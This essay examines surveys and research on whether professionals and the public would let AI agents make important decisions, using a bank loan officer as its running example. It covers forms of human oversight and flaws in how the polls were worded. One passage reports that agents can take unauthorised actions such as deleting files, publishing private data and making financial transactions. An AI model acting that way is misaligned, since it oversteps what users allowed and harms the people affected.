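# Professionals' trust in delegating important decisions to AI agents, and the role of human oversight and regulation

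## What does it mean to trust an AI agent with a decision?

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out steps towards a goal, including actions in other software such as sending an email or moving money. Surveys, laboratory experiments and legislation now address how much such a system should decide by itself. Most professionals surveyed would not let an agent make an important decision alone, and many set a condition for delegating, often that a person checks the result. What survey answers mean depends on what the agent may do, what counts as important and what the person checking can still change. It also depends on who is answering, because a professional describing their own work, an executive answering for a company and a member of the public have different things to lose.

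A loan officer at a bank might use an AI agent that can read an application, fetch the applicant's credit record and compare income with debts. Depending on how the bank has set it up, the agent then either recommends an outcome to her or approves or refuses the loan itself.

### Advising, acting and answering for the result

If the agent only recommends refusing a loan, nothing happens to the applicant until the officer acts. If it enters the refusal in the bank's records and emails the applicant, it has refused the loan. The same model can be used in either way. The central point of *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) is that developers choose an agent's autonomy, meaning how far it runs without its user, separately from how capable it is. A very capable agent can stop and ask before every step, while a weak one can run alone on a narrow task. The paper describes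 five roles for the user. An operator directs the work and calls on the agent for help, a collaborator shares the work with it, and a consultant gives it feedback and preferences. An approver steps in only to clear obstacles and sign off consequential actions. An observer can only read the activity log and press an emergency stop.

Delegation means giving an agent the authority to decide or act, rather than asking it for advice. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) defines it as the transfer of authority to carry out tasks on a user's behalf. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, also includes assigning responsibility and accountability. A bank can delegate a task without delegating the decision or the responsibility for it. Collecting payslips and calculating a debt ratio are tasks, while choosing whether to approve the applicant's loan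 is a decision. Responsibility means answering to the applicant, the bank's managers and the regulator if the decision was wrong, and it stays with people even when the agent has done everything else.

It is hard to decide which people should be responsible for an AI agent's decisions. An officer who signs two hundred decisions she had no time to read is responsible for outcomes she could not influence. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) counts this among the most serious failures of badly designed oversight because it creates an illusion of human control.

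People seem to answer the two questions differently. *Will Agents Replace Us?* (Balic, 2025) surveyed 130 people, recruited mainly around an online event about AI and programming. About 73% wanted humans to have final decision-making authority. Respondents were more divided on who should be responsible for an agent's decisions, with 43% spreading responsibility across developers, users and the agent itself, and 27% placing it on the developers. The sample is small and self-selected, and the printed questionnaire does not match the paper's table of answers, so the percentages deserve little weight.

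A human signature does not always settle who made a decision. The EU's Court of Justice has held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision (Baum and Laux, 2026, *Constitutive vs. Corrective*). A court may therefore reject a bank's claim that its agent is only advisory.

### What makes a decision important

A decision is important if getting it wrong would have serious consequences, if it is hard to reverse, or if it significantly affects another person's money, job, health, liberty or rights. Tomašev and colleagues treat the severity of a failure and whether it can be undone as separate properties of a task. Sending an email can't be undone the way drafting it can, even though the text is the same.

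Canada's federal government has made this kind of grading an administrative procedure. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a mandatory questionnaire with 65 questions about risk. It assigns each automated decision system to one of four levels, based on factors that include its effects on people's rights, health and economic interests, how long those effects last and whether anyone can reverse them. The 2023 text of the Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* described the effects of decisions as typically "reversible and brief" at the lowest level and "irreversible and perpetual" at the highest. It allowed a system to decide without direct human involvement at the lower levels but required a human to make the final decision at the higher ones. The government amended the directive in June 2025, according to its *Progress on AI in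 government*, and the current tool still ties the extent of human involvement to the level.

These rules bind federal departments, not banks, but the same grading can easily be applied to bank decisions. A slightly larger overdraft would rank near the bottom and a refused mortgage much higher. The mortgage also shows that a reversible decision can have irreversible effects, since the bank can reopen the file next month, but someone else may have bought the house by then.

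Lending also poses a problem of what Tomašev and colleagues call verifiability, the ease of checking whether the outcome was right. Missed payments eventually reveal a loan the agent should have refused, but nothing similar reveals a loan it should have granted, because the rejected applicant never had the chance to repay. The officer can therefore work with the agent for years and learn a good deal about its mistaken approvals but almost nothing about its mistaken refusals.

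### Trust, reliance and calibration

Trust is a person's willingness to depend on a system because they expect it to perform as it should. Reliance is what the person then does with the system, whether they accept its output, check it, override it or refuse to use it. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of automation research and the standard reference for this distinction, treats trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. Trust influences reliance, but so do workload, time pressure and self-confidence.

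An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose the officer believes, correctly, that her agent wrongly approves 2 loans in every 100. A wrong approval costs the bank €500 on a small loan and €50,000 on a large one. Checking a file costs €40 of her time and catches half of the errors. On small loans the expected loss is €10 per file, so a check saves €5 on average, less than it costs. On large loans the expected loss is €1,000, so a check saves €500. Although she trusts the agent equally in both cases, it is sensible for her to check every large loan and accept the agent's decisions on small ones without checking.

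People also sometimes have to rely on a system they do not much trust, as *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) notes. An officer with sixty files and one hour may accept the recommendations of an agent she thinks is poor, because otherwise nobody will look at the files. High use is therefore weak evidence of trust, and survey answers about trust are a poor guide to what people do when they are busy.

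The most widely used definition of trust between people, which Lee and See quote from the management researchers Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, describes a willingness to be vulnerable to another party whether or not one can monitor or control them. By that definition, an officer who accepts the agent only because she can stop it does not fully trust the agent. She trusts an arrangement that includes both the agent and her ability to stop it. The same may be true of someone who would delegate "with human approval".

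Calibrated trust is trust that matches how reliable the system is at a given task. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. Trust should also be calibrated separately for different kinds of cases. The agent may be excellent with salaried applicants and poor with the self-employed, and an officer who trusts it equally with both will be wrong about at least one group.

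Two tendencies keep people's trust from being well calibrated. Automation bias is accepting a machine's output without enough checking. Algorithm aversion is rejecting an algorithm's judgement even when it is at least as good as a person's. CNIL (2024), the French data protection authority, treats blind acceptance and rejection on principle as parallel errors, either of which can make a human and machine together perform worse than the machine alone. Both have a long history outside AI. Lee and See recount how the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. They also cite paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their benefit.

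How often a person agrees with an AI agent does not show whether they are making an error, or which one. Suppose the agent gives 100 recommendations to approve or refuse, of which 90 are right. One officer overrides only the 10 wrong ones and makes 100 good decisions. Her colleague overrides 10 right ones and makes 80 good decisions, fewer than the 90 the agent would have made alone. Both officers accepted 90% of the recommendations. This is why Raees and Papangelis favour measuring appropriate reliance, the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect and act accordingly.

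By definition, refusing to delegate is algorithm aversion only if the algorithm would have done at least as well as the person. A professional who refuses because nobody has shown them how the agent performs on their cases may have well-calibrated trust.

### Forms of human oversight

Broadly, human oversight is any arrangement that lets people understand, approve, correct or stop what an AI system does. Gaube and colleagues use a stricter working definition, in which one or more people deliberately monitor a system and intervene when needed. They consider oversight effective if it makes harm less likely and less severe. Oversight arrangements differ mainly in when a person can act and on which decisions.

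With a human in the loop, a person must approve each decision before it takes effect. Baum and Laux compare this person to a gate. For example, an agent can prepare a loan, but the money isn't paid out until the loan officer signs.

**Monitoring with power to stop.** With a human on the loop, the agent acts by itself while a person monitors it and can step in. Baum and Laux call this a switch. For example, the agent might queue the loans it approves and pay them out at five o'clock unless the loan officer objects. On an ordinary day, her screen could look the same as it would if each loan needed her approval. But if she were out ill, all the queued loans would still be paid out, whereas none would be if they needed her approval.

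A person can be in the loop without overseeing anything. A loan officer who clicks "approve" on every application is causally necessary to each loan but oversees none of them, which is why Baum and Laux reserve the term "human overseer" for someone prepared and able to intervene. Agents make oversight harder because, even if the officer approves each loan, the agent takes many smaller steps beforehand, such as choosing which record to search or which of two conflicting payslips to believe. Approving every action in a long task is inherently impossible, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), and monitoring requires a signal that distinguishes bad actions from merely unusual ones.

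**Review after the fact.** Each Friday the officer, or preferably someone who did not handle the files, reads a sample of the week's decisions. The reviewer may find that the agent has been refusing self-employed applicants with sound accounts, and have its settings changed. The change helps future applicants, but it helps those already refused only if the bank reopens their files. If the bank holds all letters until the review is done, the review can still stop a decision, and it belongs with the two forms above.

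In an **appeal by the person affected**, the applicant starts the process and an employee decides the case afresh. Appeals can reveal wrongful refusals that the bank would otherwise never see, provided that applicants know they can appeal and why the agent refused them. They do little to catch wrongful approvals, because hardly anyone appeals an approval. The 2023 text of the Canadian directive required departments to offer any available recourse and, at the higher impact levels, to explain the denial of a benefit to the person concerned.

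Before releasing the agent, the bank tests it on old applications and compares its choices with what happened to the loans. The old files don't show how refused applicants would have done if they had received loans. Another limit is specific to agents. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that developers build agents to work flexibly across contexts, so no one can list in advance all the sequences of actions they might take.

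A bank can also set limits beforehand and revise them as it learns. For example, it might let the agent approve loans up to €5,000 but never refuse any loan. Baum and Laux consider such adjustable limits a form of human control in their own right, and think they may still work when agents act too fast for anyone to follow.

In practice a bank would combine several of these arrangements. The agent could approve small loans within its limit but need a person's signature for mortgages, while staff review a weekly sample of all its decisions and customers can appeal any of them. EDPS (2026), the data protection supervisor for the EU's own institutions, likewise recommends oversight in proportion to the risk. In a survey question, "with human oversight" can refer to any of these arrangements, and respondents may well have different ones in mind.

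### Agents at work in late 2026

In late 2026, agents such as Anthropic's Claude Cowork already take a loosely worded request and work out the steps themselves. *Babysitting AI Agents* observes that this gives them more discretion than earlier automation had. Mitchell and colleagues describe organisations deploying agents at scale for multi-step work. They also list unauthorised actions agents can take when things go wrong, including deleting files, publishing private data and making financial transactions. Delegation is becoming a common way of working with AI, but early adopters are a poor guide to workplaces in general. Even among Balic's technically minded respondents, only 23% reported in spring 2025 that they were deploying agents.

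## How many workers would let an agent make important decisions?

Published figures range from under 10% to 40%, but the surveys covered different groups and asked different questions. Few pollsters have asked workers directly whether they would let an AI agent make an important decision alone. More often, they ask how comfortable people are with agents, where people turn first when making a decision, or whether AI should have any part in a particular decision.

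### Comfort with agents in the Workday survey

Workday, which sells software for managing staff and finances, including AI agents, commissioned Hanover Research to survey 2,950 people across North America, Asia-Pacific, Europe, the Middle East and Africa in May and June 2025. The results, published that August, show that 75% were comfortable with agents working alongside them and recommending new skills, but only 30% were comfortable with an agent managing them and 24% with agents operating in the background without human knowledge (Workday, 2025). *The Secret to AI Optimism and Adoption Is Setting Boundaries*, a company blog post, reports that 40% were comfortable with agents making big financial decisions.

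Computer Weekly's *Workday research* quotes the full report, which defines "AI agents" as systems that perform tasks and make decisions with some independence, within a defined scope, on behalf of a user. If respondents saw that definition, they were thinking of agents rather than chatbots.

The 40% figure comes closest to measuring trust in AI with important decisions, but being "comfortable" with AI "handling" one could mean different things. A finance director could say yes whether she would let an agent send a batch of payments or only prepare it for her signature. The blog post is also inconsistent. Elsewhere, Workday combines AI making critical decisions with AI operating unnoticed, and puts comfort with both at 24%.

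It is also unclear whether 40% is low. Workday presents it that way, just after citing 39% as evidence that people trust agents to be fair and accurate in managing IT systems. The 40% probably comes from a question about comfort with AI, and the 39% from one asking respondents to compare AI with people. Workday reports results of the comparative kind in an e-book for chief legal officers, which a Chinese document site lists as Workday's *工作中的人工智能代理* (2025) ("AI agents at work"). In that e-book, 41% trusted humans more than AI in compliance, risk and governance, while the rest could trust both equally or trust AI more. A 39% share preferring AI to people would be high, while a 40% share comfortable with AI may well be low, so comparing such figures directly is not a sound way to rank tasks.

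Workday's press release and blog post both refer to knowledge, so the 24% figure is about agents that people do not know are running. News outlets changed this to agents that people do not supervise. ASIS International's *You’re Not My Real Boss! Workers Balk at AI Agent Managers* reported the figure as comfort with AI that operates "without direct human oversight", and ITPro's *Workers view agents as ‘important teammates’* described agents operating "autonomously and without human supervision".

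The phrase "without human knowledge" in Workday's press release describes something more extreme than an unsupervised agent, because nobody can oversee an agent they do not know about. Staff at a bank, by contrast, may know that an agent approves small loans even though nobody checks its decisions. Some respondents may have objected only to the secrecy, so the share who would accept an agent working openly but unsupervised is probably higher than 24%. Workday's blog post instead has "without their knowledge", which could describe an agent that the IT department knows about but the respondent does not.

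Computer Weekly wrongly reported that 30% were uncomfortable with being managed by an agent, when 30% were comfortable with it.

### Who answered Workday's questions

The headline of Workday's press release and the company's web page for its report, *How AI agents are reshaping your workplace*, both refer to "75% of employees". The note on method at the end of the release describes the same people as full-time "decision-makers and software implementation leaders", meaning people who choose software for their companies or oversee its introduction. UNLEASH's *7 in 10 leaders think agentic AI will drive financial success* (2025) consistently calls them leaders, while TechRadar's *Don't call AI agents boss* calls them workers. TechRadar also applied two results to workers in general that Workday had reported only for finance staff, including the finding that just 12% worried about losing their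 jobs.

Decision-makers do not represent the workforce, though the press release is not false, because most of them are employees too and many have a boss. One respondent quoted in the e-book said of AI agents that employees "don't want them acting as managers or decision-makers", but this is a leader's impression of other people's views.

Leaders seem to trust AI more than their staff do. *Everyone worries Gen Z trusts AI too much* (Batchelder, 2026) draws on a survey in which Charter questioned 5,002 people who use AI at work. Only 16.3% of employees trusted it over their own judgement, but about one in three executives and managers did. There is a similar gap in trust in employers. In Workday's survey, 83% trusted their organisation to use agents for the benefit of both employees and the business. SHL, which sells hiring assessments, surveyed US workers in October 2025 for its *AI at Work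 in 2025*. Only 27% said they fully trusted their employers to use AI responsibly, according to HRTech Cube's *New Research From SHL Reveals a Major AI Trust Gap*. The word "fully" explains some of the difference, but many of Workday's respondents were also in charge of introducing the software. Workday's figures of 30% and 40% may therefore be too high for ordinary workers.

Workday's survey does not establish its claim that experience with agents builds trust. Among respondents whose organisations were still exploring agents, 36% trusted their organisation to use them responsibly, compared with 95% among those further along. Workday compared different organisations at one time rather than following the same ones over time. Companies whose leaders already trusted agents would have been quicker to adopt them, which could produce the same gap without anyone changing their mind.

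Answers also vary by country. In Singapore, only 8% were comfortable being managed by an agent, according to Workday's *Sharp Contrast Revealed*. The worldwide 30% is an average of countries that may differ widely, so it depends on how many people Hanover recruited in each region.

### Polls of workers themselves

Pegasystems, which sells software for automating company workflows, had the polling firm YouGov survey more than 2,100 working adults in the US and UK who used digital devices for their jobs. The survey, which Pegasystems published in 2025 as *Workers Embrace Agentic AI Despite Concerns About Trust and Reliability, Says Research*, found that 58% were already using AI agents.

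That is a surprisingly high figure for the time, more than double the share of Balic's respondents who were deploying agents. It is so high because the definition of an agent covered any AI-powered tool that can help with tasks such as generating content or analysing data, and gave chatbots and virtual assistants as examples. A worker who had asked a chatbot to shorten an email could therefore count as a user of agents. ITPro's *Workers are warming to agentic AI, but concerns over accuracy linger* inflated the figure further by reporting that nearly six in ten used agents daily.

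Pegasystems published nothing on whether workers would let an agent make decisions. The survey does show some reasons they hesitated to use AI at all. A third worried about the quality of the work, and 30% did not trust the accuracy of the answers. When asked what needed to improve, 42% chose accuracy and reliability, 39% better training for users, and 33% more transparency about how AI makes decisions. About 40% were uncomfortable submitting work that AI had produced. These reservations are about output that a person will still use or hand in, so they apply even when the person makes the decision.

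*Workplace Trust in AI* (O'Bannon, 2026), published in August, reports a survey of more than 1,000 employed Americans by Resume Now, which makes an AI tool for writing résumés. Respondents were asked about their default first step when making a decision at work: 74% chose their own judgement, 23% coworkers or managers, and 3% AI tools or automated systems. The headline figure, that 97% put human judgement first, combines the first two groups.

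The finding that only 3% start with AI does not show that few would let it decide. A manager who thinks a problem through herself, then gives it to an AI system and accepts its answer, would be among the other 97%. One who asks AI for options first and then makes up her own mind would be among the 3%.

Resume Now also asked which source people rely on most in decisions that are both high-stakes and time-sensitive. This time 60% chose their own judgement, 33% other people and 7% AI. The share choosing their own judgement fell by 14 points, mostly because more people would turn to colleagues, while AI's share rose from 3% to 7%. O'Bannon's article describes workers as relying more on human judgement when the stakes rise, but these figures show a slight shift towards AI. Because the question combined high stakes with time pressure, we can't tell which caused the change, and respondents may have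 chosen AI because they thought of it as fast.

If AI and a coworker disagreed, 72% of respondents would follow the coworker and 28% the AI. Those were the only choices reported, so anyone who would have checked for themselves had to choose one of the two. A quarter of respondents said elsewhere in the survey that they do not use AI at work. If none of them chose the AI, then about 37% of those who do use it would follow it over a coworker.

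The survey also had workers name the one area in which they trust AI most. Research and information gathering came first with 24%, and planning or strategy got 3%. That 3% leaves out anyone who trusts AI with strategy but trusts it slightly more with research.

Other surveys by the same company make workers look either wary of AI or careless with it, depending on which result one reads. *More Than a Third of Workers Say They Rarely Check AI Output* (2026), in Trade and Industry Development, reports that 35% of workers said they rarely or only occasionally review what AI produces before using it. In another survey, Resume Now found that 63% thought AI should not be involved in hiring or promotion decisions. But in the company's 2025 research, 68% believed that AI's involvement makes decisions on pay and bonuses fairer, and 94% wanted an independent third party to review pay algorithms. These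 results don't strictly contradict one another, since a person can begin with their own judgement and later paste in an AI's answer unread.

The most direct evidence on workers comes from a poll of 1,126 US adult citizens that YouGov ran for its own website in late June 2026. Among the workers in the sample, 61% said they would definitely not let AI decide, without human review or oversight, whether they or a coworker is laid off, and 49% said the same about whether they get a raise or promotion. Fewer opposed letting AI evaluate their performance (42%) or assign their daily tasks and set their schedule (31%). This order fits the idea that people resist more when a decision could do more harm and is harder to reverse, as with a layoff that could end a career.

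Workers who use AI often were much more willing to let it make decisions about their work. Among those who use it at least daily, 59% would definitely or probably let it evaluate their performance, compared with 8% of those who never use it. For assigning tasks and schedules, the shares were 69% and 14%. As with Workday's figures, it is unclear how much of the gap arises because using AI makes people more willing, and how much because willing people use AI more.

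These questions are about decisions made about workers, such as layoffs, rather than decisions workers would otherwise make themselves, such as which supplier to pay first. A person may well be more willing to let an AI system make the second kind, because delegating it saves them time and the consequences fall partly on someone else.

### The public as a benchmark

Between July 5 and August 1, 2026, researchers led by a team at Rutgers University surveyed 5,154 US adults online for the National AI Opinion Monitor survey series. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that fewer than one in ten would let AI decide unsupervised who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or earlier medical treatment. For each of these decisions, between 45% and 54% said AI should not be used at all. Another 34% would let AI assist with hiring decisions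 without making the final call, and 26% would allow this for parole.

YouGov's poll found a much higher figure for one of the same decisions. A quarter of respondents said they would definitely or probably let AI decide, without human oversight, whether they were approved for a mortgage or loan. The poll was taken only a week before the Rutgers team began, so a change in Americans' opinions does not explain the difference.

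The most likely reason for the gap is that the surveys offered different answers. In the Rutgers survey, people who saw some use for AI in lending could say that it should assist, and most of them evidently preferred that to letting it make the final decision. YouGov asked how willing people were to let AI decide alone, so someone with mildly favourable views could only answer "probably". YouGov also asked about the respondent's own loan, while Rutgers reported views on loan decisions in general. The samples differ too, but hardly enough to explain why one percentage is more than double the other.

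Both figures are right. About a quarter of Americans can imagine accepting an automated loan decision (YouGov), but fewer than a tenth would choose one when AI assistance is also on offer (Rutgers). The Rutgers figure is more useful to a bank that could offer either arrangement. YouGov's is a better guide to how customers might react if the bank offered only automated decisions.

The low share has been fairly stable. In 2025, 7% to 9% of New Jersey residents said AI should make the final decision on loans, parole, medical priority, college admission or hiring, according to ROI-NJ's *Rutgers researchers find broad adoption of AI in N.J* (2025). Rutgers reported that the survey, from the same project, included 1,728 residents. One state is an imperfect comparison for the whole country, but there is no sign that willingness to let AI decide has risen as fast as use. The share of American adults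 who had tried a major AI tool rose from 50% in November 2024 to 72% in summer 2026.

The public also trusts AI more to provide information than to make judgements. In a spring 2026 poll, YouGov (2026) found that 47% of US adult citizens trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to provide accurate information, 32% to make unbiased decisions, and 23% to make ethical decisions.

### What the polls can support

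Most people do not want AI to decide alone about someone's job or liberty. This finding is reasonably secure because a university project and a polling firm's own survey both support it, and neither was selling agents. It is also fairly clear that people accept AI more readily as an assistant than as the decision-maker. The polls do not establish what percentage of professionals would delegate an important decision of their own, so a vendor's claim that "only 24% of workers" or "40% of workers" would do so deserves very little weight.

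Random sampling error is about three percentage points in either direction for a random sample of 1,000 people, far too little to explain a range from under 10% to 40%. A bigger problem is that few of these samples are random. YouGov draws on an opt-in panel of people who have signed up to take surveys, and the Rutgers team used a commercial online sample with quotas for characteristics such as age, gender and region. Both then weighted the answers to match the population. Weighting can correct for having too few older people, but not for differences nobody measured. People who sign up for online surveys may be more at ease with technology than others of the same age and education, and surveying more of them would not correct for that. A probability-based panel, such as the one used for the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), avoids much of this bias by choosing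 people at random. That survey had 1,320 respondents in summer 2026, about a quarter as many as the Rutgers one.

GCheck surveyed 1,500 full-time US employees for its *Automation Anxiety Report*, using the polling platform Pollfish in a single 16-hour window in April 2026. It found that 61% wanted human review of hiring decisions involving AI. The median respondent finished in under five minutes, which is long enough to give a first reaction to AI in hiring but not to think through what an agent would be allowed to do, how often it makes mistakes and who could reverse them.

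Sponsors also decide what to ask and which results to put in the headline. Workday's conclusion, that companies should set clear boundaries and keep people in charge while they adopt agents, suits a company that sells both agents and the software to manage them. The answers may still be accurate, but readers need the exact question and the full list of possible answers, which press releases seldom include. Resume Now's results are easier to assess than Workday's because O'Bannon gives the percentage for every answer, which shows that the 97% combines two of them.

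Finally, nearly all the questions are hypothetical, and many respondents have a limited understanding of AI. When the Rutgers team asked people whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, the average score was 48%. Daily users averaged 49%, although 82% of them said they understood the basics. Someone who knows little about AI may refuse an agent that would do the job well or accept one that would do it badly, so it is hard to say in which direction the polls are off. People also may not report their views faithfully at work. In GCheck's survey, 45% said they raise concerns about AI's risks more strongly than they personally believe. An anonymous poll removes some of the reasons for doing that, but a manager who asks her own team the same questions may hear more reluctance than the team feels.

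## What do people mean when they answer "it depends"?

If a colleague asked the loan officer whether she would let an AI agent approve mortgages alone, she might answer that it depends. She could mean at least five things. She might let the agent approve small loans but not mortgages, because mortgages matter more. She might accept it for mortgages too, as long as a person checks its work. She might first want the law or the bank's own rules to settle who is liable for a bad loan. She might want to see a year of the agent's results with applicants like hers. Or she might have no view and want to avoid committing to one.

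When a loan officer answers "it depends", what the bank would have to do depends on which condition she has in mind. It might have to limit the loan size, add a human signature, consult its lawyers or run a trial. If she has no view, none of these would help much. The conditions can also overlap. An officer who wants to see the agent's record may ask for a human signature in the meantime, then drop that demand a year later if the record is good. A colleague who thinks every applicant is owed a decision by a person will still want the signature, however good the record is.

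### How a middle option changes the result

Survey researchers have been testing middle and "no opinion" options since the 1940s. The usual method is to ask two similar groups the same question but offer the option to only one of them. Kalton and Schuman reviewed these experiments in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* (1982). In a series by Stanley Presser and Howard Schuman, explicitly offering a middle option raised the share choosing it by 10 to 20 percentage points. In another series, by Kalton and colleagues, the increase was 15 to 49 points.

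A low figure for "it depends" may simply mean that the survey didn't offer it as an option. *Artificial Intelligence and the future of work* (2025), which reports on an EU Eurobarometer survey of 26,415 people in spring 2024, lists "it depends" as an answer that people had to volunteer. Only 4% did so when judging the impact of AI, while 9% said they did not know, according to Euronews (2025). This is about as close as any large survey of AI at work has come to recording a plain "it depends", but the question was about AI's effects, not about delegating decisions. No published survey on AI agents appears to have offered a plain "it depends" and then asked people why they chose it.

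A pollster who drops the "it depends" answers and reports the ratio of yes to no among the rest assumes that people who choose the middle would otherwise have divided like everyone else. Presser and Schuman found that the middle option did draw roughly proportionately from both sides, but this pattern did not hold in two of the three comparable experiments by Kalton and colleagues.

Many people with no opinion will give one anyway, which is a separate problem. When Schuman and Presser asked about proposed laws that hardly anyone could have heard of, 30% of respondents expressed a view. Adding an explicit "no opinion" option cut that share to 10% or less.

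The effect is just as clear in online polls, the method used for most surveys about AI agents. Elkjær and Wlezien (2024), in *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, asked 4,810 US adults about eight political issues and gave a random half of them a "don't know" option. People without the option could skip a question, but they did so only 10 times in 19,240. Among people with the option, 15% of answers were "don't know" or skipped. Average support for the policies was 67.3% of all respondents without the option and 58.8% with it. Among those who gave an opinion, the balance differed by only about one point, too little to distinguish from chance. The share saying yes in a poll about delegation could therefore fall by several points just because the pollster added a "don't know" option. The option made the most difference among people who knew little about politics. Since Americans did poorly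 on the Rutgers team's quiz about AI, many answers about agents may depend just as much on whether the option is offered.

Jon Krosnick, a leading researcher on questionnaire design, has long warned about the opposite error, in which people who do have an opinion may choose "no opinion" to save themselves the effort of working it out. He calls this satisficing. Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues (2002), in *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality*, analysed nine experiments and found that the least educated respondents were the most drawn to the option. But O'Muircheartaigh, Krosnick and Helic, in *Middle Alternatives, Acquiescence, and the Quality of Questionnaire Data*, used a 1992 Eurobarometer experiment on attitudes to science and technology and found that a middle option reduced random error without making the answers less valid. A poll on delegation would probably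 do best to offer a conditional answer and find out separately whether the person has a view.

Sturgis, Roberts and Smith (2014), in *Middle Alternatives Revisited*, asked people why they had chosen the middle answer. In 2008, interviewers asked each of 3,113 people in Britain one of three questions, about the European Commission, nanotechnology or genetically modified food. They then asked anyone who answered "neither agree nor disagree", or its equivalent, whether they had no opinion or an opinion right in the middle. Only 13% to 25%, depending on the topic, said their opinion was in the middle. After the researchers also sorted the answers people gave in their own words, between three quarters and nine tenths of the middle answers turned out to mean "don't know".

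People who said they were interested in politics or science made up a larger share of those who gave these disguised answers than of those who openly said "don't know". Sturgis and his co-authors think such people were embarrassed to admit they had no opinion. Professionals answering questions about AI may feel the same pressure, particularly if their employer has just bought AI tools.

The British figures can't be applied directly to "it depends", because the researchers deliberately chose topics that few people thought about, and AI at work is no longer one of them. "Neither agree nor disagree" is also literally true of someone with no opinion, whereas "it depends" at least suggests that something would change the answer. The share of answers with no opinion behind them is probably lower for "it depends", though nobody has measured it. Some people with conditional views also answer "don't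 know". *Scale-sensitive response behavior* lists reasons other than ignorance for choosing that answer, including mixed feelings when the question offers no middle option.

### One poll, two headlines

The CIPD, the British professional body for human resources, polled more than 2,000 people about AI and important decisions at work. Of those polled, 63% would trust AI to inform such decisions but not make them, 35% would not trust it to make them and preferred human intelligence, and 1% would trust it to make them.

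News coverage in January 2025 presented the poll as good news for AI. FM Business Daily's *Almost two thirds of people would trust AI to inform important work* (2025) and HRreview's *Nearly two out of three ‘would trust AI to inform important work’* both led with the 63%. An equally accurate headline would have been that 98% would not let AI make an important decision, which is the sum of the 63% and the 35%. The published headlines are about taking advice from AI, so a reader who wants to know whether people would give an agent authority needs the 98% figure.

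Even the 35% is hard to interpret. In the CIPD's wording, these people would not trust AI to *make* important decisions, and neither would the 63%. Only their preference for human intelligence suggests that they would also refuse AI's advice.

The poll had no option for people who would let AI decide under certain conditions. A manager willing to let an agent choose suppliers after a six-month trial would have had to choose between advice only, which is less than she would accept, and full trust, which is more. The 1% therefore includes only people who would accept AI's decisions unconditionally, and it would probably have been higher if the poll had offered an option with safeguards.

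In the comments, some business leaders and human resources staff wrote that decisions affecting people need human oversight and empathy. Others wrote that it depends on the decision, and that trust in AI has to be built over time. Three of the loan officer's five possible meanings therefore appeared without a pollster suggesting them. The CIPD does not say how many people made each comment or how it found its respondents, so the comments show only that some people hold these views. Its summary of the comments does not mention law or liability.

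### Sorting a hundred answers

An answer of "it depends" can be counted as either support or opposition. Suppose 100 professionals are asked whether they would let an AI agent make an important decision in their work, and 10 say yes, 35 say no and 55 say it depends. A company selling agents could announce that 65% are open to letting AI make important decisions, while a trade union could announce that 90% refuse to let it do so unconditionally.

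The pollster could sort the 55 by also asking, "What would have to be true before you let the agent make this decision?" Suppose they answer as follows.

| Answer to the follow-up question | Number of people |
|---|---|
| The decision would have to be a minor one | 15 |
| A person would have to approve each decision | 18 |
| The agent would need a good record on cases like mine | 9 |
| Rules would have to settle who is liable | 5 |
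| I don't really have a view | 8 |

The 15 who would delegate only minor decisions have in effect said no, because the question was about an important one. The 18 who want to approve each decision would let the agent do the work but keep the decision for themselves. That leaves 24 people who would delegate an important decision, either now or once their condition was met (the original 10, plus 9 and 5). Another 68 would keep it, and 8 don't know. The share willing to delegate is therefore 24%, almost two thirds lower than the vendor's 65%. It could have been closer to 65% with a different split. For example, if 40 of the 55 had wanted a good record, half of the sample would be willing to delegate, either now or once they had seen one.

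To test whether people mean the conditions they name, a researcher could ask, "If that were in place, would you let the agent decide?" A professional who still says no was either refusing politely or has another objection that she did not mention.

The list of answers would influence the results. Kalton and Schuman describe an experiment in which one group chose what they most wanted in a job from five options, and another group answered in their own words. Nearly everyone given the list picked something on it, but almost 60% of the free answers matched none of the five options. A careful pollster would therefore let some of the 55 explain their answers before showing anyone a list. That takes longer and costs more because someone has to read and classify the replies.

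### When the pollster writes the condition

*85% Reject an AI Boss* (Meyers, 2026) reports the results of one-question polls that the newsletter Daily Tech Insider ran between March and August 2026. Most of the conditional answer options stated the condition. Five of the polls were about giving AI authority or letting it act.

| What the poll asked about | Most restrictive answer | Middle answer | Most permissive answer |
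|---|---|---|---|
| Working for an AI boss (August) | No: 85.4% | Maybe, with human oversight and appeal rights: 13.4% | Judge it by results: 1.3% |
| An agent on a work computer (July) | Suggestions only: 72.8% | Selected folders and apps, with full audit logs: 23.7% | Broad access, approval for sensitive actions: 3.5% |
| Autonomous AI at work (June) | Not without real-world proof: 78.3% | If it saved enough time and money: 15.1% | Yes: 6.6% |
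| Google's Gemini Spark doing everyday tasks (May) | No: 62.8% | Low-stakes chores only: 32.1% | The remaining 5% or so |
| Claude running tasks on a Mac (March) | No: 65.4% | Only under close watch: 31.5% | The remaining 3% or so |

The newsletter chose the conditions in the middle column, so they are not necessarily the ones people want most. In July, 23.7% accepted limited access together with full audit logs. The result does not show which condition persuaded them, or whether they had thought of logs before reading the option. The question about an AI boss similarly combined oversight with appeal rights, so a reader who cared about only one had to accept both or neither.

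Some of the answers in the outer columns are also conditional. The 78.3% who chose "Not without real-world proof" in June may include many people who would delegate once they had seen that proof. They might have seemed more open-minded if the newsletter had worded the answer as "yes, once it has proved itself". In July, even the most permissive answer reported required approval for sensitive actions, so the poll cannot show how many readers would have let an agent take an important step alone.

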